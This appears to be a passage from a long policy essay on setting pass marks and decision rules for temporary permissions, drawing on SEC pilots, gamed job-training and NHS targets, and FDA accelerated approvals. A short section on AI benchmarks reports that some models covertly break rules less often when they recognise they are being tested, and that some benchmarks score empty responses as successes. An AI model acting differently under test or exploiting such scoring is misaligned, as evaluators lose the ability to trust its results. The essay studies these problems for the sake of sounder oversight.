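Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether each switch misled readers, and many were probably harmless. But they cite a 2015 review of earlier studies, in which switching favoured statistically significant results in about half the trials where researchers had checked for this. Their audit took one to seven hours per trial, far less time than running one. But only the journals could publish a correction, and they had already published the faulty papers. Whoever checks the result of a council's fixed test should therefore be free to publish the findings without the council's consent.

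### Detailed plans and advance decisions

Registration may also fail because the entry is too vague. *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one crosses the threshold for significance. It found no meaningful difference in p-hacking between registered and unregistered studies. Registered studies with a complete pre-analysis plan, which sets out how the researchers will analyse the data, showed significantly less p-hacking, but many registered studies had no such plan or one too loose to constrain the researchers.

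This matters for the invented city, whose test allows at most 12 breaches at 400 sites. Suppose inspectors find 16, but the vendor points out that five of them are at sites where the homeowner departed from the plans the AI system had approved. If those five don't count, the system has 11 breaches and passes. Both ways of counting are defensible, so the January text has to specify which one applies. It should also specify what happens when inspectors can't get into a garden, and whether a loose handrail counts as much as a deck that could collapse.

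Psychology journals have tried a stronger commitment, the Registered Report, in which they review a study's plan and decide whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the Registered Reports. Scheel and colleagues think less selective publication, fewer false positives, or both could plausibly explain the gap. Researchers may also prefer the format for hypotheses they doubt, which would exaggerate the difference.

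A pass mark is unlikely to have as large an effect. A Registered Report removes the reward for a positive result because the journal will publish the study either way, but in a conversion test the vendor still gets its permanent permission only if the system passes. The city could remove the reward for the inspectors who measure the result, by paying them the same whatever they find and promising in January to publish their report.

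In this research, a plan made beforehand seems to help most when it is detailed and public, and when someone independent compares it with the results. Registration alone does much less, and it is far from universal even in medicine. *Registration of published randomized trials* estimated that the share of published trials that were registered rose from 25 per cent in 2005 to 52 per cent in 2015.

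### The short-sale pilot

Pre-registration affects what researchers report, but a temporary permission also requires an official to act on the report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has run experiments where it had to report the results and act on them.

The best-known pilot concerned short sellers, who sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. From 1938, the "uptick rule" let them sell exchange-listed shares only at a price above the most recent different price, to stop them from pushing a falling share price down further. The SEC proposed suspending the rule in 1976, but withdrew the proposal in 1980 after the New York Stock Exchange and others objected that prices might become more volatile. A similar rule for Nasdaq shares began in 1994 as a temporary measure, and the SEC renewed it every year for over a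 decade.

In 2004, the SEC decided to run a trial. According to its staff study, *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions Under the Regulation SHO Pilot* (2007), the agency sorted the companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large US companies, by exchange and then by the value of shares traded each day. It then picked every third company on each list, starting with the second. It suspended the price restrictions for these companies, giving short sellers a temporary permission that covered about a third of the shares, and used the other companies as controls. This method left little room for favouritism, though it was not strictly random, and the two groups looked alike on most measures before the pilot began.

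The SEC named three options in advance: remove the restrictions for some or all shares, adopt one uniform restriction, or leave the rules unchanged. It also listed what it would measure, including volatility and liquidity (how easily people can trade without moving the price). But it did not tie any option to a particular level of volatility or liquidity, so it had no preset rule for choosing between them.

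The pilot began in May 2005, and the staff compared how each group changed over the first six months. In pilot shares listed on the exchanges, short sales rose from 24.41 to 26.32 per cent of trading volume. In the control shares they slipped from 24.27 to 24.16 per cent. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(26.32 − 24.41) − (24.16 − 24.27) = 2.02 percentage points

The restrictions had therefore held back some short selling. On the first day, the listed pilot shares did about 0.24 per cent worse than the controls, but the gap did not last. Intraday prices became somewhat more volatile for smaller companies and less so for larger ones.

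The staff also looked for "bear raids", in which short sellers push a price below its true value and profit by buying the shares back before it recovers. Such raids should cause more sudden drops that quickly reverse. The pilot shares did have more of these drops over five-minute periods, but they had just as many extra sudden rises that reversed, which raids would not produce. The staff concluded that lifting the restrictions had not harmed the market overall. They warned, however, that traders might behave differently under a permanent change, and that manipulators might have held back because they knew people were watching.

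Outsiders could check this work because nine exchanges and other market bodies published their short-sale data. Four teams of academics sent the SEC completed studies. At a public roundtable in September 2006, nine of the 12 outside experts explicitly supported removing the restrictions and the other three gave no direct opinion, according to a speech from the SEC (2006).

### Repeal and partial return

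The SEC had no pass mark for the pilot, but it ran a careful trial and followed the evidence. It proposed repealing the restrictions in December 2006, and the repeal took effect in July 2007. It had already extended the pilot to August 2007 so that the exemption would not lapse while it decided. Langton (2007), in *SEC moves to close loopholes in short-selling rule*, quotes the SEC's explanation that the restrictions "modestly reduce liquidity and do not appear necessary to prevent manipulation".

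The SEC's *Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2007), which announced the repeal, reports that the New York Stock Exchange supported removing the restrictions. But the exchange warned that the market had not fallen sharply during the pilot, so nobody knew how unrestricted short selling would affect the market in a crash. Another commenter wanted a "circuit breaker" that would take effect after a 10 per cent fall.

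The financial crisis began that year. Share prices fell steeply, and many people asked the SEC to restrict short selling again. In February 2010 it adopted a narrower rule. Under the SEC's *Amendments to Regulation SHO*, once a share falls 10 per cent in a day, short sellers may sell it only above the best price any buyer is offering. The restriction lasts for the rest of that day and the next. The SEC calculated that the rule would have affected about 4 per cent of shares on an average day between April 2001 and September 2009, but only 1.3 per cent in the calmer years from 2004 to 2006, when most of the pilot took place.

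The decision was much more contentious than the repeal, which had drawn 27 comment letters. Atwood's (2010) *Divided Commission Adopted Alternative Uptick Rule for Short Sales* reports more than 4,300 letters and a three-to-two vote. The commissioners split along party lines, according to Mondaq's *The Alternative Uptick Rule*. The SEC also decided not to pilot the new rule first.

The pilot could not show what happens in a crash, so the SEC's 2010 decision was not simply a case of politics overruling evidence. But the SEC had also changed its criterion. In 2007 it relied on measures of trading, and in 2010 it gave great weight to investors' confidence in the market, which the staff study had not measured. It also acknowledged that prices had fallen in countries that kept their short-sale restrictions throughout. The SEC was open about its reasons, unlike many of the investigators in the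 COMPare trials.

A pass mark for volatility would not have prevented the reversal, since the repeal would probably have met it easily in the calm market of 2005. A better decision rule would have specified the conditions that the trial had to cover. For example, the SEC could have lifted the restrictions permanently for ordinary days, but kept them for steep falls until it had evidence from one. The invented city has the same problem if its trial year has no heavy storm, because inspectors can count breaches of the code but can't learn which decks would wash away in one.

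### The tick size pilot and the fee pilot

Two later SEC pilots ended without a permanent change. The tick size pilot, which ran from 2016 to 2018, concerned the smallest step by which a share's price can move. Congress had directed the SEC to study how this step affected the number of initial public offerings, but the directive did not specify a result that would oblige the SEC to change the rules. The pilot lapsed at the end of its term.

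The other pilot never took effect. Many exchanges pay a rebate to a broker who posts an offer to trade and charge a fee to the broker who accepts it. Critics suspect that brokers send orders wherever they earn the most, even if their customers get a worse deal, while defenders believe that rebates encourage better prices. In 2018 the SEC adopted a plan to divide 1,460 randomly chosen stocks into two equal groups. It would cut the maximum fee from 0.30 to 0.10 cents per share for one group and ban rebates for the other. The experiment would end after one year unless the SEC continued it for a second.

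The exchanges sued, and in June 2020 a federal appeals court in Washington struck the plan down. Edwards (2020), in *New York Stock Exchange LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, wrote for the court that an agency may use only the powers Congress has given it, and that a general rulemaking power does not make every rule lawful. Agencies normally adopt rules to correct problems they have identified, but the SEC had taken no position on rebates and had no particular reform in mind. It had said it would judge the pilot by whether the pilot produced "an exogenous shock that generates measurable responses". The governing statute also forbids unnecessary burdens on competition, and the plan would have imposed costs on exchanges but not on rival trading venues.

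In this pilot, the SEC specified its measurements in detail but had no decision rule, and it could not say whether any new regulation would follow. The lack of a purpose counted heavily against it in court. Edwards contrasted the plan with a two-year experimental telegram service that the same court had upheld in 1970, in which the communications regulator was testing a feasible solution to an identifiable problem.

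The ruling does not prohibit experiments. Edwards wrote that the SEC's right to adopt "experimental initiatives" was not the issue. In a separate opinion, as summarised by Sherry (2020), Judge Pillard wrote that the SEC may run pilots without specific permission from Congress, but that it had to do more to explain why there was a problem and how the rule would help.

An agency could much more easily show that its pilot has a purpose if it named the reform it was testing and the result that would lead it to adopt that reform, though no judge held that a pilot must specify such a result. The legal risk is probably lower for most AI permissions, because they relax rules for volunteers, whereas the fee pilot would have imposed new limits on exchanges that opposed them. But a rival firm that still had to follow the ordinary rules might object.

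### From a measured effect to a decision

Suppose the invented city randomly sends half of its permit applications to the AI system and half to human examiners. Inspectors visit 400 sites from each group and find breaches at 4 per cent of the AI's sites and 3 per cent of the humans'. The random assignment makes this a fair comparison, but the council must still decide whether saving homeowners three weeks justifies one extra unsafe deck in every hundred.

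The result is also uncertain. With samples of this size, the AI's true breach rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 points lower than the humans' to 3.5 points higher. The trial found no significant difference, but this does not rule out harm, which small trials are especially likely to miss. The council needs to choose a margin beforehand, such as "no more than 2 points worse than the human examiners". This trial would not meet that margin, because the true gap could be 3.5 points. If the observed rates stayed the same, inspectors would have to visit about 2,600 sites in each group to rule out a gap of more than 2 points. The SEC staff had far more data, but they too reported several findings as "no evidence" of an effect without saying how large an effect would have mattered.

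Splitting the applications can also change the comparison, because human examiners with half their usual workload may check each plan more carefully. The AI system would then look worse than it would against examiners with a full workload. The control group in the short-sale pilot could have had a similar problem if traders moved between the two groups of shares.

The evidence from research journals has a more basic limit, because it comes from researchers deciding what to claim rather than regulators deciding what to allow. An investigator whose trial fails may lose a prominent publication, but nobody's business closes. A council that ends a permission has to face the vendor, builders and homeowners who depend on it, so officials may be less likely than scientists to keep to a public, detailed plan. Those being tested also have different incentives. Companies in the Russell 3000 did not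 choose to join the short-sale pilot and had little to gain from altering its results, while an AI vendor's future revenue may depend on passing. The vendor's situation is closer to that of job-training programmes whose funding was tied to measured results, or drug companies whose product licence depends on a confirmatory trial.

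## Studies of gaming when a target decides the outcome

Under the US Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982, more than 620 local centres trained poor adults for work. The centres could largely decide whom to admit and how to train them, but the Department of Labor set them numerical standards, such as a minimum share of trainees in work at the end. It adjusted these for local unemployment and the kind of people each centre served. A centre that beat its standards could add as much as 20 to 30 per cent to its regular budget, as Heckman, Heinrich and Smith explain in *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2002). Managers could not pay this money out as bonuses, but they valued it because they could spend it more freely than ordinary funds.

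### Choosing when to count trainees

The programme's purpose was to raise trainees' lifetime earnings. To measure that, officials would have had to wait years and estimate what each trainee would have earned without the training. The Department of Labor instead counted how many trainees had a job on the day a centre formally closed their case.

The centres chose that day. Under an earlier programme, some had kept people enrolled for two or three years after last seeing them, which left failures out of the figures. JTPA therefore required a centre to close a case once the trainee had gone 90 days without training.

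Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe how the centres timed case closures within those 90 days. If a trainee had a job when training ended, the centre usually closed the case at once. Otherwise, it waited until the trainee started work or, failing that, until the last day allowed. If the centres had counted everyone on the day training ended, their employment rates would have been 20 per cent lower on average.

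This could have been innocent, because a centre might have spent the 90 days helping people find work. To test this, Courty and Marschke looked at the end of the financial year, when each centre still had open cases for some unemployed trainees and could count them in either year. Suppose the standard is 64 per cent and a centre has closed 200 cases, 130 of them (65 per cent) with a job. If it also closes ten cases without one, its rate falls to 62 per cent and it loses the award, so it does better to wait until the new year. A centre at 75 per cent can close all ten now and still pass, and one at 50 per cent will miss the award either way. Centres did close these cases sooner when they were far above or far below the standard, which is hard to explain as help for the trainees.

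The gaming also seems to have harmed the programme's true goal, as Courty and Marschke conclude in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004). Trainees' earnings rose least at the centres that gamed most, perhaps because staff spent time managing closing dates instead of training people. But badly run centres may have had more reason to game, so that comparison alone does not prove that gaming caused the smaller gains.

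### Short-term scores and long-term gains

Even without gaming, the count might have been a poor measure of how much the training helped. A trainee who earns $20,500 but would have earned $20,000 without the training counts as a success, while one whose earnings rise from $4,000 to $8,000 may not, if they are out of work on the day of the count. Medicine has a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, which are early signs used in place of the outcome that matters.

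Heckman and colleagues could check this because 16 centres had taken part in a randomised experiment. Accepted applicants at these centres were randomly assigned either to a group that could use the programme or to a control group that could not for 18 months. The difference between the two groups' later earnings gives the average gain from access to training. The economists divided the participants into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, education and training centre, then compared each subgroup's gain over 18 and 30 months with its average score on the short-term measures.

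They found essentially no correlation. A later version of the analysis, *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011), reports 32 comparisons between a short-term measure and a long-term gain. In 20 of them, groups with higher scores gained less. Among women, for example, an extra $1 in hourly wages at the end of the programme was associated with a gain about $578 smaller over 18 months. No measure explained more than about 12 per cent of the variation in gains. Only one of the 32 relationships was significant at the 5 per cent level, and in that one higher scores were also associated with smaller gains.

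These figures are imprecise because the estimated gains for many groups were uncertain, so the scores may have been somewhat more informative than the figures suggest. For men, employment three months after the programme was positively related to earnings gains. The experiment also can't show whether the standards made staff work harder. But of the six similar studies that Heckman and colleagues found, four agreed with theirs and two had more mixed results. The study most favourable to short-term measures examined a programme that trained people for a single occupation, caring for others at home. A short-term measure may therefore work better for a narrow task, which would help a city that only wants to know whether an AI system can approve garden sheds.

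The standards also gave centres a reason to engage in cream skimming, which means selecting people who would do well without help. A Tennessee study cited by Heckman and colleagues estimated that the share of trainees finding work would have fallen from 70.7 to 61.6 per cent if eligible people had enrolled at random. Part of that gap may reflect who chose to apply. But in Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers favoured applicants with worse prospects, even though this hurt the centre's score.

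Cream skimming probably did little to reduce total earnings, because training seems to have helped people with good and bad prospects by similar amounts. Among women in the broad middle of the earnings range, the estimated gain over 18 months was fairly constant at $800. But the law also directed centres to serve those most in need, and cream skimming would have left some of them out.

An AI vendor that decided which cases its system handled could similarly lower its breach rate by passing every awkward deck to the human examiners, just as it could by refusing unusual applications.

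### Eight-minute ambulances

English health targets had stronger incentives. From 2001, the Department of Health gave each hospital trust zero to three stars a year, based largely on a few key targets, and extended the ratings to ambulance trusts in 2002. Newspapers and television reported the results, and the chief executive of a trust with no stars could lose their job.

Ambulance trusts had to reach 75 per cent of category A calls, emergencies that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. The target had existed since 1996, but some trusts managed only about 40 per cent in 1999–2000. After the target began to count towards trusts' star ratings, even the worst trust reached nearly 70 per cent, as Bevan and Hood report in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

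Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, the health regulator at the time, then looked at how the response times were distributed. For example, a trust might receive 1,000 category A calls, reach 700 in time and need 50 more to meet the target. A clerk could then "correct" 50 response times from between eight and nine minutes to just under eight.

| Response time | Calls as they happened | Calls as recorded |
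|---|---|---|
| 6–7 minutes | 95 | 95 |
| 7–8 minutes | 88 | 138 |
| 8–9 minutes | 80 | 30 |
| 9–10 minutes | 72 | 72 |
| All calls within 8 minutes | 700 | 750 |

The trust now hits its target exactly, although no ambulance has arrived any sooner. Nothing about roads or traffic changes at eight minutes, so the number of calls reached in each successive minute should fall gradually. These invented records instead show a spike just before eight minutes and a gap just after. Crews who hurried to beat the deadline might also cause a small spike, so inspectors should check the original records before accusing anyone. The Commission found evidence that staff had "corrected" times in a third of ambulance trusts.

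Trusts could also reclassify calls. The share of emergencies they labelled category A ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent, and they disagreed about when to start timing a response. Some patients in urgent need waited behind less serious cases that fell into category A. There were strong allegations that some trusts had moved ambulance depots from the countryside into towns, which would raise the overall percentage but leave rural patients waiting longer.

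The target probably also brought some real improvement. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compares the four countries of the United Kingdom, which all had the same eight-minute target. England was the only one that tied the target to a public ranking and the only one that met it, while the others missed it by wide margins. Altering times between eight and nine minutes might raise a trust's result by several percentage points, but could hardly raise it from 40 to 70 per cent. Reclassifying calls could raise it further, and Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine.

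### Waiting times in English hospitals

Another target required hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients stayed longer than that, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3 per cent did. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found evidence that the shorter waits had made patients more satisfied.

In 2004–05, hospitals reported meeting the four-hour limit for 96 per cent of patients, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said their visit had been that short, up from 69 per cent two years earlier. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but since that share also rose, waits probably did get shorter, though by less than the official figures suggested.

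Hospitals had several ways to improve the figures without improving care overall. Doctors reported that managers brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while performance was being measured. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of letting them in. Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds, because a separate target limited how long a patient could wait for a bed.

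The worst documented harm came from a target for new eye patients. One large hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. But waiting times for planned operations show why ministers liked targets. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than 12 months, compared with 10 per cent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

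The publicity that encouraged gaming may also have driven the improvement. Bevan and Hamblin describe a Wisconsin experiment in which researchers published the quality ratings of one set of hospitals, sent a second set their ratings privately and gave a third set none. Hospitals with public ratings made significantly greater efforts to improve, because poor performers feared for their reputations. New York State published death rates after heart surgery, and by 1992 its risk-adjusted rate was the lowest in the country. But other researchers found that such reporting gives doctors a reason to turn away the most difficult patients.

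### The baseline in Utah's preschool contract

Measured success also depends on what people think would have happened otherwise. In 2013, Goldman Sachs and a family foundation agreed to invest $7 million in preschool places for poor children in Utah, according to PBS's *Wall Street sees preschool as an investment opportunity when local governments don't*. Under this "pay for success" contract, they would get their money back, with a return, only if the programme met agreed outcomes. One aim was to keep children out of special education, which costs far more than ordinary schooling.

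School officials expected 110 of the 595 children in the programme to need special education, but in the first results only one did, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Utah Preschool Program Yields First 'Pay for Success' Payout* (2015). The state therefore paid Goldman $260,000 for the other 109, or about $2,400 a child.

The New York Times then asked nine early-education experts to review the results. K-12 Dive reports that the experts found irregularities and said the 99 per cent success rate rested on a "faulty assumption". School officials had used a test to predict which children would need special education, and the programme took credit for nearly every child who turned out not to need it. Some of those children would not have needed it even without preschool.

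The size of the overstatement depends on how many of the 110 children would have needed special education without the preschool programme. If only 30 would have, the programme kept 29 children out of it instead of 109, and the state paid almost $9,000 for each. If only one would have, the programme made no difference, yet the reported success rate would still have been 99 per cent. The payment figures would be the same in both cases, so they don't show how much the programme helped.

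United Way of Salt Lake's *Investing in Our Future* explains that in such contracts an independent evaluator measures the outcomes that the contract names. The evaluator can count children in special education correctly and still report a misleading success rate if the parties have already agreed on a bad baseline. The parties can agree on one without acting dishonestly, because officials who want a programme to go ahead and investors who want a return both have reasons to accept a generous forecast.

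In the invented city, the baseline is the human examiners' breach rate. An AI system with a 5 per cent breach rate looks better than the examiners if the council takes the baseline from an old survey that found 8 per cent, but worse if inspectors visit a random sample of recent human approvals and find 3 per cent. The council should therefore have the same inspectors measure both rates in the same months.

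### AI leaderboards and benchmarks

AI developers can also choose which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

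A vendor that enters several versions of a system and reports only the best result can raise its score by luck alone, as can a researcher who reports only the best of several trial outcomes. In the invented city, a bad system had a 19 per cent chance of passing a 50-site inspection. If the vendor entered five equally bad versions, the chance that at least one passed would be about 65 per cent. The city can prevent this by making the vendor register a version before the inspection and by counting every attempt.

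A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, can also contain mistakes that reward failure. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) audited several benchmarks for AI agents and found that one counted empty responses as successes, so an agent could earn points by doing nothing. They found that faults like this can make an agent's performance look up to twice as good as it is. Anyone setting a pass mark for an AI system should first check how a system that does nothing, or refuses everything, would score.

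AI adds a problem that the training centres and ambulance trusts did not have. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that some models covertly break rules less often when they recognise that they are being tested. A good result in a pre-release test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the system may behave differently in real use. Records from real use are better in this respect, though a vendor can still select cases or change how it records them.

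### How well the safeguards worked

The Department of Labor kept changing the JTPA rules as it learned how centres responded. The 90-day limit stopped centres from leaving unsuccessful cases open for years, but they could still choose when to close a case within the limit, and Courty and Marschke measured how they used that choice. In 1990, the department began to count employment and earnings over the three months after a centre closed a case. This longer period should have made the choice of closing date matter less.

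The change also gave centres a new date to prepare for. Courty and Marschke surveyed some of them in 1994, and nine of the 11 administrators who answered the relevant question said that staff had begun to monitor former trainees during the three months after the programme. One centre called them in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13, offered counselling and help finding a job to anyone out of work, and made no further contact after week 13. Some of this help may have had lasting value. But in the randomised experiment, which began before the change, measures taken three months after the programme usually predicted long-term gains even less well than those taken on the last day.

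Officials also dropped a measure of cost per trainee placed in work because it had discouraged longer training. From 2000, the programme that replaced JTPA compared people's earnings before and after training, which should have reduced the advantage of picking people who already earned well. But people often enter training just after their earnings have dipped, so their pay would tend to recover even if the training were useless. Courty and Marschke suggested, but did not test, counting employment on a random day within a long period so that a centre couldn't prepare for a particular date.

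Outside checks caught some gaming in England. In 2002, auditors made spot checks at 41 hospital trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. An earlier inquiry found that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Five of those cases came to light only after outside pressure. Bevan and Hood stress that nobody audited the figures systematically, although the organisations the government was rating supplied much of the data. They note that ministers had little reason to look for gaming, since finding it would have spoiled their own success.

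A later review of the ambulance service changed the target. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes a new seven-minute target based on when the right vehicle arrives. This gives managers less reason to send an unsuitable vehicle just to meet the target, though they could still misrecord the time.

Goodhart's law suggests that a measure may track its goal less well once rewards depend on it, and researchers can also test for gaming by checking whether this happens. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke compare the correlation between a measure and the true goal before and after the measure starts to count, and treat a fall as a sign of gaming. They found evidence consistent with such a fall in a public organisation. The invented city could do the same by recording both code breaches and flooded cellars from the start. If breaches fell after the test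 began but floods did not, the council would have reason to suspect the breach figures.

Courty and Marschke argue that designers can't tell how easily people will game a measure until it is in use, because the staff who work with it every day learn things about it that the designers don't know. This is a problem for a city that fixes its test in advance and makes a permission permanent after a single trial, because it can't correct the measure from year to year as the Department of Labor could. A dry run helps only partly, since people have less reason to game a measure while nothing depends on it. The city would do better to use a measure that has already been used to decide real cases elsewhere.

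## Accelerated drug approvals and their confirmatory trials

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let companies sell some drugs before showing that patients benefit, provided they run a trial afterwards to find out. The agency created this scheme, called accelerated approval, in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis. It has the longest record of any kind of conditional permission with a named later test. Pharmacy Times (2025) counts 328 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2024, 205 of them since 2014. Most were for cancer drugs, which most of the research also covers.

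### From surrogate endpoint to full approval

For an ordinary approval, a company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer, or feel or function better, which can take years. For accelerated approval, improvement on a surrogate endpoint is enough if the FDA considers that endpoint "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", a statutory phrase quoted in the FDA's *Project Confirm*. Companies developing cancer drugs mostly use the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink or disappear. But a patient whose tumour shrinks may die just as soon if it grows back or if the drug does harm.

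The FDA approves each drug for particular uses, called indications, such as lung cancer that has returned after chemotherapy. One drug can therefore have full approval for one cancer and accelerated approval for another.

When the FDA grants accelerated approval, it and the company agree on a confirmatory trial and on dates for finishing and reporting it. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a traditional one. If not, the company may withdraw the indication or the FDA may revoke it. The FDA can also leave the approval in place while the company runs another trial, and people in the field call such an approval "dangling".

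One example from the FDA's *Ongoing* list is Beqalzi, which received accelerated approval in May 2026 for a type of lymphoma, a blood cancer. By 30 September 2030, the company must complete a trial that randomly assigns patients to Beqalzi or a placebo, each alongside another drug. The main outcome is progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies.

This requirement has a metric, a measurer and a date, but lacks the other three parts of a complete test. It has no pass mark, because it doesn't specify how many extra months would be enough. The trial will have a threshold for statistical significance, but in a large trial even a very small benefit can meet it. The requirement also has no fixed consequence, since the label of a drug with accelerated approval states only that continued approval "may be contingent upon" a trial verifying the benefit. The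 approval has no end date and continues until somebody acts, so the default favours the company.

Some requirements are even weaker. For Tecelra, a treatment for a rare soft-tissue cancer, the FDA asked for a more precise estimate of the response rate and of how long responses last. Even an excellent result would not show that patients live longer. The equivalent in the invented city would be to let an AI system approve decks because its paperwork looked right, then make the permission permanent after checking more of the paperwork.

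Accelerated approval can also make the confirmatory trial harder to run. Patients who can get a drug from their doctor may not want to join a trial that could give them a placebo. Companies therefore often run the trial in patients at an earlier stage of treatment, who can't yet get the drug. The invented city would have a similar problem if it opened the AI system to every homeowner and only then looked for volunteers to wait three weeks for a human examiner. Randomising applications from the first day would be easier.

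### The reform of 2022

In December 2022, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which lets the FDA refuse accelerated approval until the confirmatory trial is under way. Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* explains that some companies had not finalised a trial plan or enrolled a single patient more than a year after approval. Under the law, the FDA "may require, as appropriate" an early start, but Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025) reports that the agency generally intends to require one, according to its draft guidance. RAPS's *Accelerated approval* reports that the FDA also said it would set conditions for the trial by the day of approval, which might include enrolment targets and other milestones.

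FDORA also made it easier to end an approval. Previously, a company that refused to withdraw an indication could demand a public hearing. Now it can meet the commissioner or a delegate and appeal in writing, and the public can comment. An FDA spokesperson quoted by HealthDay (2024) said the change would let the agency withdraw approvals "more quickly". The FDA first used the new procedure against Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer. The FDA's *Withdrawn* list shows that Pepaxto lost its approval in February 2024, three years after receiving it.

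Some evidence supports requiring confirmatory trials to start early. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, studied 102 cancer indications that the FDA eventually converted to full approval. Conversion took a median of 2.8 years if the trial was under way at the time of accelerated approval and 5.6 years if it was not. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, found a similar gap for withdrawals, with medians of 3.8 and 7.3 years.

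These gaps probably overstate the effect of starting early, because companies may move faster when they have a promising drug. Among the converted indications, those whose trials showed longer survival took 2.2 years to convert and the rest took 3.7. A delay may therefore be a warning sign in itself. The rule could also keep some useful drugs from patients. Serebrov (2025), in *US FDA weighs in on timing of confirmatory trials*, reports that the rule has worried companies developing drugs for extremely rare diseases, which may struggle to find enough patients for their trials.

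*Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of the 67 US cancer drug approvals still awaiting confirmation in August 2025 had passed the deadline for their confirmatory trials. Many of these approvals predate the reform, so this is not yet a fair test of it.

Companies are also late with studies that the FDA requires after ordinary approvals. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, describes Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases that the FDA approved in 2021 despite objections from its own experts. The agency required a safety study of 300 patients, but by autumn 2025 the company had enrolled only 21. Meanwhile, the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused, and in April 2026 it proposed withdrawing the approval.

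### How many approvals became permanent

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 cancer indications to which the FDA gave accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, ten had been removed from the label and seven were still pending. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46, so the FDA must have converted at least nine without evidence of either.

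*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) found similar proportions in a later group of approvals, as did Tibau, Hwang and colleagues for the scheme's first 30 years. The three groups of approvals overlap, so the findings don't independently confirm each other.

| Study | Years of approval | Indications | Converted | Withdrawn | Pending | Conversions with evidence of longer survival |
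|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2013–2017 | 46 | 63% | 22% | 15% | 19 of 48 (includes approvals up to 2023) |
| Naci and colleagues | 2012–2020 | 90 | 57% | 18% | 26% | 25 of 51 |
| Tibau and colleagues | 1992–2022 | 166 | 61% | 18% | 20% | 34 of 102 |

Most conversions without evidence of longer survival rested on another surrogate. Of the 48 conversions that Liu and colleagues examined, 21 relied on progression-free survival and seven on response rates. In the one other case without survival evidence, the FDA granted the conversion despite a negative confirmatory trial. Evidence on quality of life was even scarcer. Only 35 of the 102 trials that Tibau, Hwang and colleagues studied reported it, and 14 of those found an improvement.

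A conversion can be justified without evidence of longer survival. Delaying a tumour's growth can spare a patient pain, and a survival benefit is hard to detect if control patients switch to the new drug once their cancer grows. In 11 of the 26 such conversions that Naci and colleagues found, nobody yet knew whether the drug extended life, but in the other 15, trials had found no survival benefit.

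Earlier research showed the same disagreement over what should count as success. In *Assessment of the Clinical Benefit of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2019), Gyawali and two other researchers reviewed 93 cancer indications that the FDA had approved by May 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for 19 of them, improvement on a different surrogate for 20, and improvement on the surrogate used for approval for another 19. The FDA took a more favourable view of approvals over the same period. According to RAPS's *Accelerated Approval in Oncology*, the agency's review found that only 5 per cent had left the market. But companies had not completed the required trials for 40 per cent, so the low withdrawal rate is weak evidence that the drugs work.

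Edward Cliff, quoted in AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), warned that after a conversion it also becomes harder for the FDA to get companies to finish further trials on time and to withdraw drugs. A regulator that converts an approval on weak evidence may therefore never get better evidence.

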